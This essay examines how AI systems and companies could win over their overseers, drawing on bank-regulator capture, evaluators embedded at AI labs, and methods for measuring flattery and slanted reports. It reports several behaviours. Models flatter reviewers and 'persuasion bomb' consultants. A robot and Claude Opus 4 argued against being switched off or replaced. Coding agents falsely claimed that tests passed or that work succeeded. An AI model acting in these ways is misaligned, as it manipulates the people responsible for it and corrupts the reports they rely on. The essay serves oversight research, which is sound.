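Regulatory capture happens when an agency that should protect the public comes to serve the industry it regulates. Economists have traditionally explained it by self-interest, such as regulators' hopes of getting jobs in the industry. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators who expect nothing in return can also come to see the world as the industry does.

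Kwak describes three ways cultural capture can happen. Regulators are more willing to accept the views of people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American financial regulators had similar educations to the bankers they oversaw, met them often and admired their expertise. Cultural capture can happen without anyone planning it, unlike normative control, in which employers deliberately try to shape how their staff see themselves.

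Cultural capture is hard to prove. Many economists who had nothing to do with banks also favoured light regulation before 2008, so some regulators may just have found the arguments convincing. The same doubt applies to the influence of status in AI oversight. If a system solves problems that its reviewer can't, her deference might be cultural capture or a sensible response to its record. Her deference is more suspicious if it extends to questions the record doesn't cover, such as whether the system should have fewer restrictions.

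Examiners who work inside banks are especially at risk of being won over by them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one person told him that within three weeks on the job they had seen capture set in. But the examiners were placed inside the banks because they could get information there that they couldn't have got from outside.

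### Evaluators inside an AI company

AI companies have begun to copy this arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

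There is a strong case for having evaluators work inside an AI company. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and an evaluator who stays outside sees only what the company chooses to show her. Moving her inside reduces that problem but gives her colleagues to like and a workplace to belong to. Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Sharing information this way helps an investigation, and it is also how people come to feel part of a group.

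OpenAI has kept its evaluators at a greater distance. It signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. This distance may reduce the assessors' exposure to social influence, but it is also likely to limit what they can see.

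#### Could the company win them over?

Critics think the comparison with bank examiners is too generous to the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemical post written a month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) points out that bank examiners work for a government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR, which has about 35 employees, takes no money from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties resemble the shared identity and social relationships that Kwak describes.

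The prospect of a job can also win supervisors over. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a 19-page standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its checklist includes a question about whether any evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing or for a direct competitor. One member of a team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own published disclosures, so the problem was the narrow question, not concealment by METR. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

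None of this shows that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator anxious to please would have had reason to make that less prominent. But the redactions leave the public, like March and Simon's director, with a conclusion and without the evidence behind it. Because readers can't check that evidence, they have to rely more on METR's independence, so its ties to Anthropic matter more.

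#### Could the model win them over?

These criticisms concern loyalty to a company. An evaluator could also become loyal to an AI system, and the two loyalties would sometimes conflict.

| Situation | Evaluator loyal to the company | Evaluator loyal to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to release the model, but tests reveal a problem | Plays the problem down | Plays the problem down |
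| The company wants to retire the model because its replacement is safer | Agrees | Looks for reasons to keep it |
| The company blames the model for an incident that its own staff caused | Accepts the company's account | Defends the model |

A supervisor's loyalty to the company is hardest to distinguish from loyalty to the model before a release, because both the company and the model benefit from a favourable finding. Decisions about retiring a model would reveal more when the evidence favours its replacement, because the interests of the company and the model would then be more likely to differ.

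A company can reduce evaluators' loyalty to it by letting someone else pay them, accepting a waiting period before it hires any of them, and rotating staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that proposals for embedded evaluators borrow from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for a federal regulator. But these measures would do little about an evaluator's attachment to a model, which she may use to write code, search documents and draft her findings, and can keep using after she leaves the company's offices.

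Rotating evaluators would work less well than rotating factory auditors. A factory can get an auditor who has never met its manager, but a new evaluator of a popular AI system has quite possibly talked to it for months. A developer could ask evaluators to use a rival's model for their own work, but this would be less convenient and might just make them loyal to the rival. Where possible, it would probably be better to have people judge the evidence without knowing which model produced it.

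No published evidence suggests that METR's staff have become attached to Anthropic's models or that attachment has affected their findings. The staff are unusually well informed about how such influence might work, but that may not be enough to protect them. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiments, recipients knew that a gift was meant to influence them and still favored the giver.

### No career, but every overseer at once

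Many of the reasons people are lenient with each other don't apply when they judge software. An AI system has no mortgage or career, so rejecting its work doesn't hurt anyone's prospects the way failing a colleague does. It can't offer the reviewer her next job or turn her friends against her. Its developer can do some of these things, but that would be capture by the company rather than by the AI. So for ordinary rejections, the studies of auditors and managers probably overstate the danger that a reviewer will be too lenient.

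Human cases may also understate the risk from AI, because a person can befriend only so many supervisors. A factory manager who wins over one auditor still has to face the next, so a second opinion from a stranger is a reasonable safeguard. But the same AI system can talk to every reviewer at once, and to the manager who reads their reports.

Suppose each reviewer normally misses or excuses 30% of serious faults, friendly contact raises this to 40%, and reviewers otherwise make mistakes independently.

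| Number of reviewers | Faults that get past all of them: no influence | One reviewer influenced | All influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Adding reviewers still helps, but less than the company would expect. When the agent has influenced one of three reviewers, a third more faults get through than when it has influenced none, and when it has influenced all three, more than twice as many do. The company could recover much of the difference by giving some reviewers only the code and test results, without the agent's notes. With two influenced reviewers and a third who has had no friendly contact with the agent, 4.8% of faults would get through, compared with 6.4% when all three are influenced.

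## When people responsible for an AI system take its side

Keeping one reviewer away from an agent's notes would help a company much only if friendly contact affects reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by counting the faults that professional reviewers let through after months with an agent they like. The nearest evidence comes from consultants who checked a chatbot's analysis, volunteers who switched off robots, one Google engineer, and the users who protested when OpenAI retired a model.

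In an ideal case, someone responsible for an AI system would have made an important decision in its favour, and we could rule out that they had good reasons for it. Experiments can rule out other reasons but rarely give participants any responsibility. With real overseers, we usually can't tell what they would have decided without the praise or sense of belonging.

### Asking a system to defend its own answer

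The consultants' situation is the closest to everyday oversight, because they were professionals judging work an AI system had done for them. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied what happened when 72 consultants tried to check the model's answers.

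GPT-4 tended to defend its first conclusion, even when it was wrong. When consultants questioned the recommendation, it added supporting statistics. If they pushed further, it turned to apologies, flattery and assurances about effort and openness. Continued challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, along with claims to credibility and attempts to deepen rapport. Its replies included statements that the consultants were correct, used "we" as if GPT-4 and the consultants were partners, and sometimes blamed the consultants ("it seems you did not provide any financial data"). The researchers call this pattern persuasion bombing.

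Information curation also played a part. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of an article on the study, describes large volumes of unrequested data and analysis that could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement. Because checking triggered these replies, a careful consultant would have received more of them than a careless one.

Accounts of the study differ on its size, probably because 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to check the answers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. If this explanation is right, fewer than a third did any checking that the researchers could see, which may be a bigger problem than anything the model wrote in reply.

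It's harder to say how the replies affected the consultants' decisions. The study had no control group that received neutral replies to its challenges, so we can't measure the influence of the flattery or separate it from the effect of the statistics. Some of the escalation may also be innocent, since many consultants had asked for clarification or justification, and more data is a reasonable answer to that.

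Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, objects that language models are designed to imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the researchers sorted its tactics into the ancient Greek categories of credibility, logic and emotion. He doubts that the task had a correct answer, in which case the model may just have been standing by a defensible opinion.

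The task probably did have a correct answer. It closely resembles one from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment in which some of the same researchers chose a business problem that had a right answer but was hard for GPT-4. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it. A plausible wrong answer from the model could have caused this serious loss of accuracy without any flattery.

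The age of the model is a better objection. In the newer *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five language models in everyday conversations and found unprompted persuasion in virtually all of the conversations, mostly through appeals to logic and figures. These appeals resemble GPT-4's initial defence more than its later apologies and compliments. But a definition of persuasion that covers nearly every conversation probably includes a lot of ordinary explanation.

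#### When the model gives way

Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by abandoning their answers when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models on whether they could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using 200 reviews. A follow-up message then contradicted each model's answer, whatever it was, and asked the model to reconsider. The models reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their answers. They reversed 4% to 11% even when the follow-up was just "Are you sure?"

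On average, 19.4% of all judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1% went from wrong to right, so about three in four reversals made things worse. These rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3 points, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, accuracy fell for all six models. These are older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently.

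These results don't necessarily conflict with the BCG study. The consultants often asked GPT-4 for reasons, which invited a defence. Jittham's message stated the opposite opinion without an argument, and a model that has learned to please people may treat an opinion as an instruction.

Both responses make checking less useful. An overseer learns something from challenging a system only if it reacts differently when it is wrong. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and consider three invented models:

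| Model | Changes a wrong answer | Changes a right answer | Chance the first answer was wrong: if changed / if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50% / 50% |
| Agreeable | 90% | 90% | 50% / 50% |
| Responsive to evidence | 80% | 10% | 89% / 18% |

The overseer learns nothing by challenging the stubborn model or the agreeable one, because neither reaction depends on whether the answer was right. The reactions of Jittham's models may even have been misleading. The models got about 60% of the reviews right at first, and the paper's figures imply that they then abandoned roughly a third of their right answers but only about 15% of their wrong ones. Someone who took a change of answer as an admission of error would usually have been mistaken.

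Suppose an engineer asks her coding agent whether a change handles time zones correctly. If the agent replies with a page of confident reasoning, she may judge the reasoning instead of the code, which Skills4Good AI, a training company, lists as a warning sign. If it thanks her for catching a bug and rewrites the function, it may have replaced working code and left her proud of finding a bug that didn't exist. Either reply could make her more willing to approve the change. She would learn more by running the code on dates from two time zones.

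### Switching a machine off

Attachment seems most likely to matter when a system is being retired, and the most direct experiments on retirement used robots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people play a guessing game with a robot shaped like a cat. The robot was agreeable and gave intelligent advice to some players, but was less agreeable, less intelligent or both with others. Afterwards an experimenter asked them to turn the robot off with a dial while it pleaded with them not to. They believed this would permanently erase its memory and personality.

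People took about 35 seconds to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot, three times as long as they took with the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Everyone eventually switched it off. That robot also gave good advice, and usefulness is a legitimate reason to hesitate. A delay of seconds would hardly matter when the decision to retire an AI system takes months, but a manager who felt the same reluctance could keep postponing the decision without ever refusing to make it.

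In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and colleagues found that a robot's objections could change whether people switched it off. They analysed 85 people who had worked through some tasks and questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected ("No! Please do not switch me off!") and said it was afraid. Thirteen of the 43, or 30%, left it on. Everyone who heard no objection switched it off.

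The robot's plea seems to have mattered more than its manner. Half of the participants had a chatty conversation with the robot and half had a machinelike one, yet people hesitated longest when the machinelike robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression those people had formed. If AI systems have a similar effect, a company that removes the friendliness from an agent's daily notes might still find its staff hesitating to retire the agent if it objects.

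These experiments are good evidence that a robot's objection can sway people, because the researchers scripted the objection and included no information about the robot's work. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the participants had known the robot for only a few minutes, owed nothing to anyone who might benefit from switching it off, and in Horstmann's study had explicit permission to leave it on. An overseer who has to justify a decision to her manager would probably find it harder to give in.

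There doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment in which people decide whether to retire a language model that argues against being retired. However, Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no ethical options. The tests didn't measure whether the model's behavior would have changed the decisions of the people responsible for it.

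### The tester who spoke up for LaMDA

Blake Lemoine is the best-known person to have taken the side of an AI system he was responsible for checking. As an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, he began talking to LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, in autumn 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Washington Post* in June 2022 that he had come to believe LaMDA was a person.

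Lemoine sent executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it, and said Google should seek its consent before experimenting on it. Google reviewed his claims and concluded that the evidence didn't support them. It put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy, and dismissed him in July 2022.

Unlike the people in the robot experiments, Lemoine had a real oversight job, and he lost it after advocating for LaMDA. His case shows that someone with technical knowledge and an official duty to find faults can still become an advocate for the system. It doesn't show leniency, because nothing public suggests he hid bad results or went easier on LaMDA in the bias tests. He may have reported every fault he found and still believed the system deserved better treatment.

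It is also unclear how much LaMDA's conversation changed Lemoine. He was a priest as well, and he told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion in that role, not as a scientist. Someone with different beliefs might not have been moved by the same transcripts. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. Lemoine's reaction was therefore probably rare, although this comparison only covers people who spoke up. A tester who left a few awkward results out of a report would be much harder to notice.

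### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

Users later campaigned publicly to keep GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it brought the older model back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day by then.

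De Freitas's study of Reddit posts found a rise in grief and anger after the August change. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) looked more closely at what people thought they had lost, using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and coded its themes. Lai then separately searched the posts for words about losing a choice.

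| What people had lost | Share of posts | What would probably satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| A companion | About 27% | Getting the same model back |
| A tool built into their work | About 13% | A replacement that works as well, and time to adapt |
| Their choice of model | About 5% in explicit terms | Notice, and an option to keep the old model |

The percentages don't add up to 100, because some posts mentioned several losses and 59% fitted none of the researchers' ten codes. The figure for choice is probably too low, since the word search missed many posts that human readers would have included.

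Only the first kind of loss is close to loyalty as defined earlier. Someone who has spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o has a good practical reason to oppose its removal. A paying customer who objects to losing a choice may not like the model. By contrast, one user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", because intelligence didn't make up for an unpleasant character. That is nearly a statement of loyalty, though a pleasant manner is also part of what people pay for in a chatbot.

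The motives are hard to separate. By Lai's counts, 48% of the posts about work (93 of 192) also expressed attachment, compared with 24% of the other 1,290 posts. Long posts have more room for both themes, which may explain some of the difference. But one person called the model "my partner in my creative business", which could describe a tool or a friend. When a team tells its manager that retiring an agent would disrupt its work, the team may also be attached to the agent.

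Some users were attached to the model itself and not just to the name or the app. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A company therefore may not always be able to avoid such reactions by giving the replacement its predecessor's name.

#### Why the method of retirement mattered

Lai also found that people who felt forced into the change were more likely to protest in terms of rights, consent or fair treatment. Among the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such claims, compared with about 15% of all the others, including those that mentioned a removed choice in milder terms. Language of grief and friendship was about equally common in all of these groups. The 52% comes from just 16 posts, so Lai treats it as suggestive.

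If the pattern is real, a company could reduce anger over retiring a model by giving notice and keeping it available for a while. People might still be just as attached to the model, so a lack of protest wouldn't prove that users or staff felt no loyalty. Strong protest, meanwhile, might mostly reflect bad planning.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, with about four posts per account, and every post used a hashtag that campaigners had adopted. These posts can't show how common the feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. People also write posts on X for an audience, and some may have exaggerated their grief to get OpenAI's attention.

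The August reversal is in one way a stronger case of influence on oversight than the experiments and Lemoine's advocacy, because a company changed a retirement decision. But the people who changed it weren't necessarily attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to give paying customers a product they wanted, and complaints about lost creativity or broken workflows were evidence about how well the new model worked. At most, users' attachment added to the pressure on managers. OpenAI still retired the model six months later.

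### Good reasons to argue for a model

People who argue for keeping an AI system aren't necessarily under its influence. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists several downsides of retiring models: users lose ones they value, researchers lose the chance to study them, and retirement may pose risks to AI safety and to the models' own welfare. An overseer could cite any of these without feeling affection for the model.

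The researchers Antra Tessera and Janus, who founded Anima Labs, go much further. In *On Deprecations* (2025), they argue that retiring language models is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, addresses part of this argument, since the company could in principle run retired models again.

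Starlight (November 2026) made a related case on behalf of Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay that the lab's founders hadn't reviewed before publication. She argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, so retiring them is disrespectful. She also thinks the practice could make future models less safe. Anthropic accepts part of the safety concern, since it wants to retire models in ways they are less likely to find troubling.

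Models' statements about themselves are hard to interpret. In Starlight's own data, newer models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones. She suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. That is possible, just as a person who stops complaining may have given up rather than become content. But if both protest and calm count as signs of harm, the models' statements are weak evidence for or against her claim. Developers have also trained models in how to talk about themselves, so calm statements are just as hard to interpret as distressed ones.

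A decision based on a model's welfare would count as influence, since welfare isn't evidence about the model's work, but the decision could still be right. If a model can suffer, its overseers ought to consider this even when a replacement writes better code. A person might also conclude that a model's welfare matters from reading philosophy, without having enjoyed talking to the model.

One way to tell principle from loyalty is to ask whether someone would make the same argument for a model they disliked. Starlight's objection covers retirement in general, which is some evidence of principle. An engineer who first raised AI welfare when her favourite agent was due for replacement, and had said nothing about the previous three, would have a weaker claim to be acting on principle. She might still be right, since affection can help people notice real interests they had overlooked.

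### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A public argument in November 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report based partly on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI had also spoken publicly against giving up control.

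Amodei denied that he favoured surrendering free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling the suggestion "absurd" and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including having AI develop more powerful AI with little supervision. Axios stood by its reporting.

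People who build AI systems may support a handover for reasons other than having been won over by the systems. Mills describes how supporters argue from self-driving cars that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Someone convinced by this is responding to evidence about how well a system works, which is what overseers are supposed to do. The argument is weaker when applied to government, where people disagree about the goal as well as how to reach it, but accepting a weak argument isn't evidence that someone has been manipulated.

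AI companies may also attract people who already expect machines to surpass humans. Elon Musk has predicted for more than a decade that people will end up like pet Labradors beside superintelligent machines, so he held that view before any modern chatbot could have influenced him. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover to machines is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they don't always welcome it.

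Public denials can't rule out influence either. In Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiments, people thought gifts swayed others more than themselves, and the same could be true of executives on both sides of this dispute. They also have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully. Anthropic had become a publicly traded company the week before, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. An executive might sincerely oppose a handover in principle and still judge his own company's model too generously in the next release decision.

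To connect such beliefs to AI influence, researchers would need to know how the beliefs changed as people worked with a model. They could check whether employees favored a handover more after they started working with a particular model, or whether its heaviest users wanted to give it more authority than its test results justified. Nobody has published either comparison.

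## Measuring what the system says and to whom

A company can check how a model talks to the people who judge it before asking whether it has won anyone over. A model that never praises its reviewers, never cites other people's agreement and reports its failures in full has few ways to win them over. Gausen ranks five ways of measuring influence from cheapest to most expensive: tests of whether a model refuses to manipulate someone, automated conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with people. The two cheapest are also the most common, and they measure only what the model does.

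### What to count

| Sign | What to count | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive praise | Positive statements about the reader or her work | The work doesn't deserve them |
| "We" language | "We", "us" and "our" where they group the agent with the reader | People with power over the agent get more of it |
| Claims that others agree | Statements like "two reviewers confirmed this" | The log contains no such review, or one that checked nothing |
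| Missing bad news | Unresolved failures that appear in the log but not in the summary | The agent leaves out failures more often than successes |

Praise is hard to count fairly because people sometimes deserve it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, handle this by estimating how much praise a contribution warrants:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if that is negative)

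One method scores each sentence of a reply for praise and adds up the scores. The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the person. A child who solves 5 + 5 may deserve praise, but a mathematics professor doesn't deserve it for the same answer.

By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise, as did 15% of GPT-5.4's, 29% of Qwen3 30B's and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Rates also varied widely by subject. Claude's rate was 42% for moral reasoning and 0.3% for chemistry, so an agent may be more likely to overpraise an engineer's design than her arithmetic. Adding "What do you think?" to a message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate, from 7% to 15%.

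The models also adjusted their praise very little to what the work deserved. With GPT-5.4, the most deserving tenth of contributions warranted nearly 200 times as much praise as the least deserving tenth, but received only about four times as much.

An agent's use of "we" is easy to count but harder to interpret. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs of people such as a lead developer and a junior one. Words like "we" and "our" made up 3.7% of GPT-5's words when it played the senior person and 3.2% when it played the junior one. Human leaders also use these words more than their subordinates do. An agent that writes like a subordinate might therefore use "we" less with its manager for reasons unrelated to influence.

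To score a system's claim that others agree, someone has to find the approvals in the log and see what the reviewers checked before approving. Even a true claim can mislead if the reviewers copied one another. On one test in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models endorsed false answers 14% of the time when they worked alone and 33% of the time after seeing only wrong answers from other models.

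### Comparing summaries with logs

Software records each file a coding agent opens and each command it runs, so the log is an account of the agent's work that the agent didn't write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared logs with final reports in 5,115 sessions from real software projects. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, reports mentioned about 9% of what the agent had done.

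Most of these omissions are probably harmless, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened. False claims are worse. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. It also found that 69% of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. The agent only then discovered that its new code was discarding every instruction meant to create the missing tables. Agents may be especially unreliable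 when a job is going badly. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs.

A report can also be selective without containing a false claim. A simple measure of this is

omission gap = share of unresolved failures left out − share of successes left out

Suppose a log contains 40 successful checks and 10 unresolved failures, and the agent's summary mentions 20 of the successes and two of the failures. The agent has left out 80% of the failures and 50% of the successes, a gap of 30 percentage points. A good summary should have a negative gap, because the reader needs to know about failures more than successes. A single summary covers too few failures for its gap to be informative, so a company would need to average the gap over many summaries.

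A slanted report doesn't prove that the agent meant to mislead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. They point out that this could come from a habit of summarising around the plan.

### People and models as judges

Reading thousands of replies takes a long time, so researchers usually have people label a sample and a language model label the rest. They then check how well the judges agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare, so a common measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

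κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each flag 10% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If two judges who flag replies at that same rate agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect.

People only partly agree on whether praise is excessive. Two members of Vennemeyer's team reached a κ of 0.74. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition, reached 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. The team's measure still matched the teachers' judgments better than an ordinary model judge did. Given one reply that a teacher had called excessive and one she hadn't, the measure scored the excessive one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for the model judge.

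A judge that errs in the agent's favour is a bigger problem for oversight than one that errs at random. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported each of 99 claims, and checked its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, but only 36% held up in the human coding. It erred in the agent's favour 37 times and against the agent seven times. Because agreement between the model and the human coding was so low (κ = 0.185), they based no conclusions on the model's verdicts.

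More specific instructions may help a model judge. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common reporting faults to look for, it scored about 13 points higher than when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A company could also deliberately remove mention of a failure from some summaries and test a model judge on them.

### What EUDAIMONIA scores

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test models for both sycophancy and relationship-seeking. They published their test in May 2026 with results for 22 models, and have since added four more from September. It uses 969 opening messages, a third of them from real ChatGPT users and the rest rewritten from real messages. A model judge checks the replies for nine behaviours:

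- flattering the user
- going along with mistaken claims
- expressing emotions
- inventing personal details, such as a home or a hobby
- using "we" in a way that implies being human
- imitating casual human speech
- failing to make clear that it is an AI
- offering itself in place of human company
- trying to prolong the conversation

| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 67% |
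| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 14% |

Developers can reduce this behaviour when they try. They may have trained the September models on the published messages, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also came first and second on a set of longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private.

These percentages don't measure how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues chose messages likely to provoke the behaviour, and mostly included a check only if an older model had already failed it. The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on every model, but the models ranked in nearly the same order whichever judge scored them.

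Flattery was one of the hardest behaviours to score automatically. Pairs of people agreed about it 90% of the time, but the main automated judge agreed with people only 70% and the two alternative judges 65%. A developer could therefore trust the ranking more than the figure for flattery, which averaged 54% across 26 models.

The test is also a poor guide to coding agents, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose casual conversation over problem-solving. Its check on "we" is for models that speak as if they were human, so an agent that writes "we finally fixed the login bug" might well pass. None of the nine checks covers claiming that others agree or leaving failures out of a summary.

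Longer conversations can also change the results. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on the opening messages but 11th in conversations of two to five turns, largely because it flattered people and imitated human speech far more often in the longer exchanges. An engineer may exchange hundreds of messages with the same agent, far more than this test covered.

### The role-swap test

EUDAIMONIA measures how a model treats people in general, but an overseer needs to know whether it treats people differently when they have power over it. A researcher could test this by sending an agent the same mediocre design three times and changing only the description of the sender. The first sender has no role in the project, the second will score the agent's replies, and the third will decide next week whether to keep the agent. A judge who can't see these descriptions then counts the praise in each reply.

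Because the work is identical, it deserves the same praise each time, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate how much it deserves. The senders need to seem equally skilled, or the agent might reasonably encourage one more than another.

Suppose the agent praises the sender in 30 of 200 replies to bystanders and in 50 of 200 replies to decision-makers:

gap = 50/200 − 30/200 = 25% − 15% = 10 points

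standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 4 points

95% interval ≈ 10 ± (1.96 × 4), or about 2 to 18 points

Chance alone probably didn't produce this gap, but the true difference could be trivial or very large. With 800 replies in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points.

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent. If the researcher used only 20 designs and collected ten replies to each, replies to the same design would resemble one another and the real interval would be wider. She should also choose her main comparison in advance, because four signs and three pairs of roles make 12 comparisons. If these are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

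An inaccurate judge would make the gap look smaller. If the judge flags 70% of the replies that contain praise and 10% of those that don't, a true gap of 10 points will look like 10 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 6 points.

#### Power or just rank?

A manager usually has higher status than a bystander, and models respond to status. All six models that Vijjini and colleagues tested complied with unsafe requests more often when the person asking outranked them, though by only 2 to 4 points. The test therefore needs a fourth sender, an equally senior manager who has no say over the agent. If both managers get extra praise, the agent is probably deferring to rank. Extra praise for only the manager who can retire the agent would be harder to explain by rank.

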